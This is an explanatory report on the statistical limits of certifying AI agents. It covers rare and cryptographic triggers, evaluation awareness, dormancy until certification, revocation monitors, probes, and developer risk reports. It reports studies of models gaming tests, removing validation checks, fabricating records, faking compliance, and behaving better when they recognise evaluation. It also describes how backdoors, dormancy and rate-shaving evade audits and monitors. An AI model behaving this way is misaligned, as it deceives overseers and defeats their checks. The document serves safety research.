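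| A rare trigger | It leaks whenever it meets a certain file format, which a new supplier then starts to use | Tests on current tasks; enough tests to meet the trigger | A bound from an older mix of tasks |
| Evaluation awareness | It leaks only when nothing suggests a test | Records of real use; tests that it cannot tell from real use | Clean results on recognisable tests |
| A trigger protected by a secret key | It leaks only when a file contains a code that outsiders cannot forge | Records of real use; control over who can alter the model; perhaps inspection of its weights | Clean black-box tests, however many |
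| Dormancy until certification | It behaves exactly like a safe agent until the company issues the certificate | Monitoring afterwards, with the power to revoke; limits on what the agent can reach | All behaviour before the certificate |

Evidence that fails against one adversary generally also fails against those below it. The order is rough, though, because building a secret key takes deliberate work, while an outsider with lasting access to the agent's files might make the agent lie dormant without changing the model.

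### A trigger that is rare in tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a risk estimate can be when a trigger is rarer in testing than in use. The argument compares a safe model with one that gives the same outputs except on inputs containing the trigger, where it behaves unsafely. An auditor who never tests an input containing the trigger gets the same record from both models and must report the same estimate for both. Since their true risks differ, the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

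The size of the error depends on four quantities:

- $m$ is the number of test inputs, which the auditor draws at random from the test distribution.
- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- $\delta$ is the probability that an input in real use contains it.
- $L$ is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

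All $m$ tests miss the trigger with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. In use, the two models' risks differ by at least $\delta L$, so any single estimate is at least $\delta L/2$ away from one of the two true values. If both models are equally likely, an auditor who can't tell them apart will pick the wrong side half the time. Multiplying these together gives a lower limit on the average error, for whichever model the auditor's method handles worse:

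$$\text{average error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose that the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 of the coding agent's test tasks but in 1 in 100 of its tasks after the new supplier arrives. The unsafe agent leaks every time it meets the trigger and never otherwise, so $L$ is 1. A run of 30,000 tests misses the trigger 74% of the time. The average error is then at least 0.01/4 × 0.74, or 0.00185, which comes to about 18,500 leaks over 10 million tasks. The safe agent would leak nothing that year, and the unsafe one would leak about 100,000 times. (All figures are invented.)

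The bound from clean tests is still correct in this example. It says that the leak rate on the test mix is at most 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe agent leaks in only 1 in 100,000 tasks on that mix. But the bound doesn't apply to a year in which the trigger is 1,000 times more common.

To meet the trigger at least once with probability $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the permitted chance of missing it, it is enough to run

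$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. For a trigger in 1 in 100,000 test inputs, 95% detection takes about 300,000 tests and 99% detection about 460,000. Srivastava states this as the number that detection requires. The proof shows only that it suffices, but for rare triggers the exact minimum is almost the same.

Choosing better inputs helps far more than enlarging the sample. If the auditor drew tasks from the new mix, where 1 in 100 contains the trigger, 300 tests would give the same 95% chance of finding it. Srivastava's everyday examples, which involve no attacker, also call for a change of mix. Developers may test a self-driving car on data with hardly any snow and then sell it to someone in a snowy region. They may test a language model on mostly polite text, though some of its users are constantly abusive.

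### Testers who choose each input

Good testers seldom draw inputs blindly. They change the next input in response to the last result, and they can try inputs that the test distribution doesn't contain. To find a trigger that would defeat them too, Srivastava scatters it at random across all possible inputs, so that each input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of setting it off and a miss gives no hint about where to look next. Whatever the testers' strategy, $m$ tests then find the trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, and the limit becomes

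$$\text{average error} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound is much weaker because it contains $\varepsilon$ where the earlier one has $\delta$. A trigger scattered at random is, on average, just as rare in use as in testing, so the unsafe model can't be much more dangerous than the safe one. With the figures above, the guaranteed error falls from 18,500 leaks a year to about 17. After 100,000 tests, the theorem no longer guarantees any error, though there may still be one.

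The theorem therefore does not establish that skilled testers would miss a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. Many real triggers have a pattern that a tester can follow. An auditor who tried the coding agent on a range of file formats might find the new supplier's format within a day. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish tasks, removed validation checks that were in their way and fabricated records. However, a search that finds nothing gives no bound if its sensitivity is unknown.

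### Evaluation awareness

The absence of a test can itself trigger bad behaviour. Singh cites as a precedent the "defeat devices" in car engines, which kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. A language model could do the same without a special device if it could recognise tests from their content.

An agent that recognises most tests but not all can still reveal its behaviour in the ones it misses. Suppose a coding agent leaks in 1 in 1,000 tasks, but only when it sees no sign of a test. It sees no sign in 1% of the auditor's tests and in 90% of its real tasks. It would then leak in 1 in 100,000 tests, so it would have about a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without leaking. In a year of 10 million real tasks, it would leak about 9,000 times. If the auditor made the tests realistic enough that the agent saw no sign in 20% of them, its chance of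 getting through all 30,000 without leaking would fall to about 1 in 400.

#### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about which kind it was reading. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored highest in their family. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and all three companies have since released newer models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research also found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

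The choice of comparison transcripts affects these scores. Li and colleagues found that every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. The model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. An auditor who replays old conversations with a new model therefore can't assume that they look natural. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

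#### Whether models act on it

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or may behave no differently when it does. To look for a connection between awareness and behaviour, Anthropic's investigators use interpretability tools to read the model's internal states in transcripts from automated audits, and a judge model scores whether awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little or nothing about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The 43% may also be too low, since Anthropic accepts in a risk report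 that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took one in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. If the effect held generally, tests that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its misconduct by a factor of about five.

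In a November 2026 study, OpenAI found that six models did worse at respecting warnings in a test than in real use. Its researchers compared the test results with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae reports that the models did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

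The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for part of an attack. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

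An auditor therefore cannot correct test results by a standard factor, because even the direction of the error can differ between models and between tests. Comparisons between models may be more reliable. OpenAI notes that in the warnings study, models that scored higher in the test also tended to do better in real use.

### Triggers protected by a secret key

Srivastava shows that a cryptographic trigger, unlike one scattered at random, can be both rare in tests and common in use. The construction uses a trapdoor one-way function $f$, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse without a secret key called the trapdoor. Each input consists of a message $x$ and a code $\pi$. The model calculates $f(\pi)$ and behaves unsafely only if the result equals $x$.

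Whoever holds the key can compute a valid code for any message, so every input in use can carry the trigger, and $\delta$ is 1. An auditor without the key has to guess, and if messages are 128 bits long, each guess has less than a 1 in $10^{38}$ chance of success. Cryptographers believe but have not proved that such functions exist. If they do, no auditor with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the unsafe model from the safe one by its outputs, so 30 billion clean tests provide no more assurance than 30,000.

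Goldwasser and colleagues had already used cryptography in 2022 to plant undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models. Srivastava writes that their attacker acts during training, whereas in the new construction the environment in which the model runs holds the key and can create triggers on demand. Whoever controls the system after release could therefore be the attacker. The new construction is also the case that the bound for adaptive testers doesn't cover, with $\varepsilon$ close to 0 and $\delta$ equal to 1. It differs less from the 2022 work than it seems to, though, because somebody still has to put the check for triggers into the model.

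The result also depends on keeping the forward function $f$ secret. An auditor who could compute $f$ could pick any code, compute the matching message and set off the trigger on the first attempt. With many trapdoor functions, anyone can compute the forward direction, so this attacker has to hide more than cryptographers usually require. An auditor with access to the weights might recover $f$, though nobody has shown how to do this for a large language model.

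Records of real use are more promising. If the coding agent leaked a key in response to a valid code and the company had kept the input, the auditor could replay it and see the same failure. The company can also limit and record who can change the model, which would make it harder to install the check.

### Dormancy until certification

Singh considers an attacker who can influence a system throughout its life and does nothing until the system is certified. The theorem has three conditions. First, while the attacker is inactive, everything the evaluator can observe must look the same as it would with no attacker. Second, the attacker must be able to see that the certificate has been issued, and the certificate must be impossible to withdraw. Third, the attacker must keep the same access after certification, when nobody is inspecting the results.

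Let $H$ be the number of uninspected uses that the certificate permits. Let $p$ be the failure rate without an attack and $v$ the higher rate during one. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the evaluator fails to certify a system that nobody is attacking. The expected number of extra failures is then at least

$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma).$$

Suppose that the coding agent normally leaks in 1 in 100,000 tasks, that an attacker can raise this to 1 in 1,000, and that the auditor's test passes an unattacked agent 95% of the time. Over a year the attack would cause

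$$10{,}000{,}000 \times (0.001 - 0.00001) \times 0.95 \approx 9{,}400$$

extra leaks, in a year when the unattacked agent would have about 100.

A stricter test doesn't lower this figure unless good agents pass it less often. Before certification, the attacked agent and the unattacked one behave identically, so any test that passes one 95% of the time passes the other just as often. If that rate stays the same, demanding 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, or running a million tasks, would not change the formula. If the test were so hard that good agents passed only half the time, the expected damage would fall to about 4,950 leaks, but the company would lose half of its good agents. Delaying the certificate doesn't reduce the expected damage if the certificate then permits the same number of uses.

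The test's error guarantee holds throughout. It limits how often the auditor certifies an agent whose leak rate is too high during the assessment, and the attacked agent's rate was not too high then.

#### Experiments with a certificate as the signal

Singh tested the theorem on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools in a simulated bank. In all 48 runs, the agent passed its assessment. Each run then continued over the same four tasks twice, once with the attack and once without it. The attacked agents broke security rules in 96 of 192 tasks, while the agents that weren't attacked broke none in the 191 tasks they finished. If the one unfinished task counts as a violation, the attack caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29), compared with the formula's value of 4 × 0.5, or 2.

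The company might try to keep the certificate secret. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model directed the attack without seeing the certificate or the test results. It received only a signal of whether the assessment was still running, which was correct 80% of the time. The model estimated the probability that certification had already happened at 7% on average during the assessment and 74% afterwards. With an uninformative signal, the figures were 14% and 49%.

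Runs with the informative signal also had more violations after certification, 2.07 per run compared with 1.41. The evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence for the change in beliefs. When Singh filled in the missing outcomes in the way least favourable to the finding, the increase shrank to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero. Secrecy would be a weak defence for the coding agent anyway, because an attacker could probably tell that the company had started using it.

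### Continued observation and revocation

Singh's theorem no longer applies if someone keeps watching and can withdraw the certificate. The monitor that Singh proposes starts from a reference failure rate $p_0$ and compares it with many higher rates. After $t$ uses with $K_t$ failures, it calculates

$$M_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t},$$

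where the rates $r_1, \dots, r_H$ are evenly spaced between $p_0$ and 1. Each term measures how much better one higher rate explains the record than $p_0$ does. The company permanently stops the system when the average reaches $1/\alpha$. If the true rate stays at or below $p_0$, the chance of a false alarm over all $H$ uses is at most $\alpha$, although the monitor checks after every use.

With a reference rate of 1 in 10,000 and $\alpha$ at 5%, an agent that began to leak in 1 in 1,000 tasks would set off the alarm after about eight leaks, instead of continuing to about 9,500. An attacker who knew the rule could keep the rate just above the reference and get nearly 1,180 leaks through in a year without an alarm. Most of these would go undetected because the reference rate allows 1,000 leaks a year, while the agent normally has 100. A company that wants more protection would therefore have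 to justify a lower reference rate. It would also need to calculate the limit on leaks directly, as here, because Singh's general formula is much too loose for events this rare. With these figures, the formula limits the excess over the reference only to about 112,000 leaks.

In Singh's live trial, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Monitoring reduced violations per 24 task opportunities from 12.00 to 3.81, or by 68%. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 runs without an attack. Shorter runs alone account for over two-thirds of the reduction in violations. The average number of tasks carried out fell from 24.00 to 12.21, which would have produced about 6.1 violations at the original rate of one per two tasks.

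Stopping the agent can't recall a credential it has already sent. The company could replace the credential, but only if its monitor had noticed the leak. The calculation also depends on trustworthy records of every outcome. If an attacker can hide leaks from both the monitor and the auditor, the score stays low while the damage continues.

### Whether training produces such systems

These theorems prove that systems with hidden triggers can exist, but not that training produces them. Srivastava lists among the limitations that the models are worst cases and that ordinary trained models may have no such trigger. A critic could accept the proofs and still think that the coding agent's 30,000 clean tasks are good evidence.

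*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, September 2025) reported "no evidence" that the models then in use could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming, though OpenAI expected the potential for harm to grow as models took on longer and more consequential tasks. The 2026 evidence on evaluation awareness makes that reassurance harder to extend to current models, but it falls well short of showing that any of them is waiting for a chance to cause harm.

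The critic's case is strongest for the secret key. Training is very unlikely to produce a working cryptographic check by accident, so a company that controls access to its training can reasonably treat this adversary as unlikely. The case is weakest for rare triggers, which require only a change in how people use the system.

Researchers have many times measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and there is some evidence that it changes behaviour. In a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, researchers edited remarks about tests in models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when researchers removed such remarks and less common when they added them. The same study had found that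 a new training method cut covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% in the model o3. The method also made models mention tests more explicitly, so some of the improvement may have occurred because the models knew they were being observed.

Researchers in the study also gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a successor, then trained it to behave honestly. The training suppressed the sabotage, but hostile prompts brought it back. An auditor who tested the model without such prompts could have found no sabotage. The result is evidence that training can fail to remove a hidden goal, but it doesn't show how often such goals arise on their own, because the researchers planted this one.

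In one documented case, ordinary training also produced models with misleading outputs. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and faking compliance. Many faked compliance, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. The researchers found no explanation in training on human preferences, written reasoning or a general tendency to lie. The models that faked compliance seemed more dangerous than they were, so they were not hiding a danger, but the result weakens the assumption that a model will mislead its testers only if somebody designs it to.

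The reply is weak against dormancy until certification, because Singh's attacker can be a person or program outside the model, so the model itself doesn't have to be deceptive. Whether the coding agent faces such an attacker depends on who can influence the files and messages it reads. A company can investigate that without settling how training shapes goals.

In the other cases, the disagreement is over the size of the evading share, and neither Srivastava's theorem nor Singh's gives a value for it.

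### What white-box access can add

An auditor who can read the model's activations may be able to detect that it has switched to unsafe behaviour even when its output looks harmless. Srivastava analyses a probe that labels each input according to whether the switch is on. The probe's quality $g$ is its sensitivity minus its false positive rate, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one 0. If the probe flags a share $\hat{q}$ of inputs from real use and has a false positive rate $a$, the estimated share that contain the trigger is

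$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{\hat{q}-a}{g}.$$

Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and flags 190 of the coding agent's 10,000 most recent tasks. The estimate is (0.019 − 0.01)/0.89, or about 1%. That would be alarming if each trigger caused a leak. But if the probe's false positive rate were 1.9%, all 190 flags could be false alarms. The auditor therefore needs very precise error rates for this agent, but usually has only figures from other models.

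A poor probe also needs more samples, because the number required grows with $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the probe's quality. Cooney and colleagues tried two probes on trained lies. The better one had a quality of about 0.30, so it would need 11 times as many samples as a perfect probe for the same limit on random error. The other had a quality of about 0.04 and would need 625 times as many.

Srivastava presents probing as a way to overcome the limits of black-box testing, but probing also requires samples from real use. An auditor who has those samples can often find the trigger without a probe. If 1% of real tasks contain the trigger and the agent leaks each time, a sample of about 300 tasks has a 95% chance of including a leak. A substitute sample that differs from real use in 1% of tasks might leave out every trigger, and then neither black-box testing nor a probe would find the leak.

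The probe is most useful when the switch is easier to recognise than the harm. For example, an agent might encode a credential so well that no grader notices it in the outgoing traffic, or might leak credentials on only a few of the tasks where the switch is on. A probe could also help determine whether an agent treats a task as a test, so that the auditor knows which clean results to discount.

Some hidden triggers may be as hard to find in the activations as in the outputs. Common methods for finding planted triggers rely on some regularity, such as inputs with the trigger forming a cluster in the activations. Srivastava points out that a random or cryptographic trigger need not create any such regularity. If the attacker works from outside the agent, the weights contain no trigger to find. A probe might still detect unusual activity during an attack, but while the attacker is dormant,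 the activations would be the same as in an agent that nobody is attacking.

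## Writing and reviewing the certificate

The coding agent's auditor can now write up both claims. The narrow certificate gives a single limit, but the broad one needs a range because nobody knows how common hidden goals are or how many agents with such goals would evade the audit.

### Two certificates for the coding agent

Suppose the auditor draws 46,200 tasks at random from the company's logs for the last three months, and the grader flags no leaks. To check the grader, the auditor plants 100 leaks of several kinds in other transcripts, and the grader catches 89. (All figures in both certificates are invented.) The auditor can then be 97.5% confident that the grader catches at least 80% of leaks like these, and 97.5% confident that the agent produces fewer than 0.8 flagged leaks per 10,000 tasks. Together these give a limit of 1 in 10,000 on all leaks, with 95% confidence. The certificate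 could read:

> With 95% confidence, this version of the agent sends a working credential to an outside address in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. An agent at this limit would leak about 1,000 times in 10 million tasks. The limit applies to the mix of tasks in the company's logs for the last three months. It assumes that the grader catches at least 80% of this agent's leaks, that the agent behaves in use as it did in testing, and that it faces no attacks beyond those already in the logs. The certificate expires after 12 months or 10 million tasks. It expires sooner if the company changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions, if the mix of tasks changes, or if monitoring triggers a stop.

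For the broad claim, suppose the audit passes every safe agent and misses 5% of the agents with hidden goals that it is able to catch. If a share $u$ of agents with hidden goals evades the audit altogether, the audit misses $u + 0.05(1-u)$ of them in total. With an evading share of 10%, it misses 14.5%, and a pass lowers a prior of 20% to 3.5%. The auditor could write:

> The agent passed an audit for hidden goals. The probability that it has a hidden goal is between 0.06% and 34% for priors from 1% to 50% and evading shares from 1% to 50%. The probability is 3.5% with a prior of 20% and an evading share of 10%. The audit's error rates come from model organisms, and we assume that this agent's goals are no harder to detect than theirs. The certificate expires if the company replaces or retrains the model.

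The top of that range is more than 500 times the bottom. A buyer may find such a wide range unhelpful, but the auditor could give a single figure only by choosing a prior and an evading share that the tests can't determine.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Certificate | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | None | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
| Narrow | The grader flags one leak | Limit of 1.5 in 10,000 |
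| Narrow | The grader catches only 10% of leaks | Limit of 8 in 10,000 |
| Narrow | A new supplier's files cause a leak in 1 in 100 tasks | Actual rate of at least 100 in 10,000 |
| Broad | None | 3.5% |
| Broad | The audit misses 0.5% of the agents it is able to catch | 2.5% |
| Broad | The evading share is 1%, or 50% | 1.5%, or 12% |
| Broad | The prior is 1%, or 50% | 0.15%, or 13% |

The task mix has the largest effect on the narrow result. The prior has the largest effect on the broad result, and the evading share has nearly as much when both are high. Doubling the number of clean tasks would halve the narrow limit but leave the broad range unchanged.

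### Combining claims that may fail together

The narrow certificate depends on several assumptions, and the auditor may have some doubt about each. Barrett and colleagues describe two ways to work out how much confidence remains in the whole. The *product method* multiplies the confidence in each part, which is valid only if the parts are independent. The *sum of doubts* method adds up the doubts instead:

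$$P(\text{all parts hold}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - P(\text{part } i \text{ holds})\bigr).$$

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of this bound too, but the bound doesn't need it, because it is the same union bound we used for the agent's 20 failure modes.

Barrett and colleagues try both methods on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment claims that if AI enables a new type of attack, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. They assign illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to these three steps, and further confidences to the reasoning that connects them. The product method gives about 20% for the whole fragment. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the other method gives a lower bound of zero.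 To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, and a full safety case has many more components.

For the coding agent, suppose the auditor has a 10% doubt that next year's tasks will resemble the logged ones, a 5% doubt about the grader's sensitivity to this agent's leaks, a 5% doubt that attackers will stay away, and a 1% doubt that the company will deploy the version it tested. The doubts add up to 21%, so the auditor can be at least 79% confident that all four assumptions hold. If the assumptions were independent, multiplying the auditor's confidence in each would give about 80%, so independence hardly matters here.

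Whether the doubts are independent matters much more when several lines of evidence support the same conclusion, because they may share a blind spot. The cautious rule is therefore to add the doubts when a conclusion needs every part to be true, and to use the smallest doubt when any one line of evidence would be enough.

In both methods, each extra assumption that the auditor writes down lowers the total, so an argument that omits its assumptions can score higher than a careful one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, allow assessors to raise the figure by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. A reviewer can use the totals to find the weakest part of one argument, but shouldn't use them to rank arguments with different levels of detail.

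### Doubt about the argument itself

The auditor now has two figures for the narrow certificate, a 5% error rate for the statistical procedure and up to 21% doubt about its assumptions. The certificate should give them on separate lines rather than add them to get "74% confidence", because the 5% is how often the procedure goes wrong when its assumptions hold, while the 21% is a degree of belief that they don't.

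Their practical importance is easier to compare by their effect on the expected leak rate. Suppose the auditor's 10% doubt about the task mix means a 10% chance that the new supplier arrives and the agent starts to leak in 1 in 100 tasks. That possibility adds 1 in 1,000 to the expected leak rate, ten times the certified limit. Running another 46,200 tasks from the old logs would not reduce this risk.

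Bloomfield and Rushby sort the doubts that remain at the end of an assessment into three kinds. The reasoning may be invalid, the evidence may be weak, or a step may be logically valid but wrong for the setting. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add a fourth kind, doubt about circumstances outside the developer's control. Doubt about the coding agent's new supplier would be an example of this fourth kind.

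In Assurance 2.0, a *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt part of an argument. One defeater for the narrow certificate is that the agent might encode credentials in a way the grader can't read. The claim a defeater affects counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on that claim, until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a remaining doubt and assesses the risk. Until then, any probability for those claims is meaningless, so an auditor who hasn't looked into encoded credentials can't report 79%.

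Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own work, so Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the job to people who want to find gaps. The team looks for weaknesses first, followed by colleagues from outside the team and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

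Somebody still has to supply the percentages. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of the human experts in a Delphi panel, a method for collecting expert estimates. Other people can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning. But repeatable estimates may still be wrong, and for novel harms there is no record to compare them with. Monitoring after release doesn't fully solve this, because nobody can be sure that a monitor will notice a new kind of attack.

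A well-argued document can also fail if the person who acts on it doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that deadlines and AI-written documents have weakened the link between having a safety case and understanding the system. They want decision-makers to sign a statement saying that their understanding is sufficient and listing what they don't understand. Tests would check whether they can explain the argument, predict what would change it and challenge it. For example, a manager at the coding agent's company might have to explain why a new supplier could invalidate the certificate. The researchers tried the method by role-play, using a fictional robotics company that wants to adopt a coding agent, but haven't yet used the tests to measure anyone's understanding.

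### What developers publish

Anthropic came close to endorsing a numerical certificate in 2024, when it published sketches of three possible safety cases for models capable of sabotage. It wrote that a safety case should support a clear conclusion, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying the system. But it set no target, offered no bounds, and judged that none of the three sketches fully succeeded.

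One sketch shows how far such a case would be from giving a useful number. In it, a hypothetical developer monitors the model's internal activations for signs of deception or harmful plans. The developer tests the monitor on three model organisms, and it detects every case of misbehaviour. If those organisms were independent draws from all the dangerous models that matter, three successes out of three would still leave the 95% upper limit on the monitor's miss rate at 63%.

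Anthropic's later reports give overall ratings in words. Its 2025 pilot report argued separately about the model's abilities and its goals. In February 2026, the company published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* explains that Anthropic had found no sign of consistent hidden goals but accepted that rare misbehaviour in particular contexts was still possible. The finding about hidden goals is close to the coding agent's broad claim, but a reader would need a prior and an evading share to turn it into a probability.

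Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument into numbered claims, one of which is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Four claims support it, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic rates severe or pervasive misalignment "unlikely" in two of these claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two, so the conclusion is stronger than any of the claims supporting it.

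This reasoning can be sound if the four kinds of evidence are at least partly independent, because each can then lower the probability further. But earlier and current models may have passed similar tests, so a model that can evade those tests could make both kinds of evidence look good.

Verbal ratings also make changes hard to interpret. The August report raised the rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic was right to respond to the evidence, but a customer can't tell from the two words whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. A precise percentage with no method behind it would be worse,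 and Balesni and colleagues warned in 2024 that such figures would very likely be miscalibrated. A developer could avoid both problems by attaching a range to each word, such as "low (between 0.1% and 2%)".

#### Outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed two parts of the August report and had very different access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change while it reviewed their text. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find gaps in its argument but can't check it against evidence that the developer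 left out.

METR also saw extensive non-public data for the part on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who looked only at the overall rating would have missed that difference.

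Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

#### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to make the argument earlier, by producing structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover training quality, model containment and live monitoring. They do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express points out, so even a complete safety case of this kind wouldn't replace either of the coding agent's certificates.

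OpenAI's review process resembles what Barrett and colleagues recommend. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article, someone who didn't write the safety case writes a dissent, looks for holes and assesses the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi approves of OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. For the coding agent, counting attempts would give the auditor many more events than counting only completed leaks.

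Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a plan to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. In November, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks. Perplexity could help developers decide when they need stronger evidence, but it can't measure how likely a model is to deceive anyone or cause harm.

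### Whether high-assurance safety cases are realistic

Some people in AI safety hope that developers of very powerful systems will have to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe is tiny. According to one sceptical argument, developers would have less than a 20% chance of meeting a standard such as 0.25% risk over a company's whole lifetime if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts.

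Part of the argument concerns theft. A company would have to protect its model's weights against the most determined operations of the most capable states, which the sceptic thinks no AI company is likely to manage in time. The rest mainly concerns scheming. Even if the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on model organisms all looked favourable, the sceptic would still put the probability of scheming at about 3%, and gives only about a 15% chance that the evidence will look that good. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13:1 in favour of safety. (The exact change in odds is 12.3 to 1.)

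That further evidence might show that the model isn't scheming, or that the company's controls would stop it if it were. The sceptic sees about a 40% chance that no affordable set of controls could reduce the risk tenfold, and about a 25% chance that none could reduce it fourfold. A fourfold reduction would lower the risk from 3% to 0.75%, still three times the limit.

The broad certificate leads to a similar conclusion. To bring the probability down from a prior of 20% to 0.25%, an audit would have to miss no more than 1% of agents with hidden goals, counting those that evade every test as misses. Establishing that miss rate with 95% confidence would require the audit to catch all of about 300 independent examples, while the UK AI Security Institute's study of trained lies had 13 organisms.

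These percentages are one person's judgements, and nobody can check their calibration. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact values. Someone four times as optimistic would start from 0.75% instead of 3% and still need a further threefold reduction. A breakthrough in reading models' internal reasoning could change that conclusion, but the sceptic thinks one is unlikely in the time available. Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work, but the company would then also need a reason to trust them not to sabotage it.

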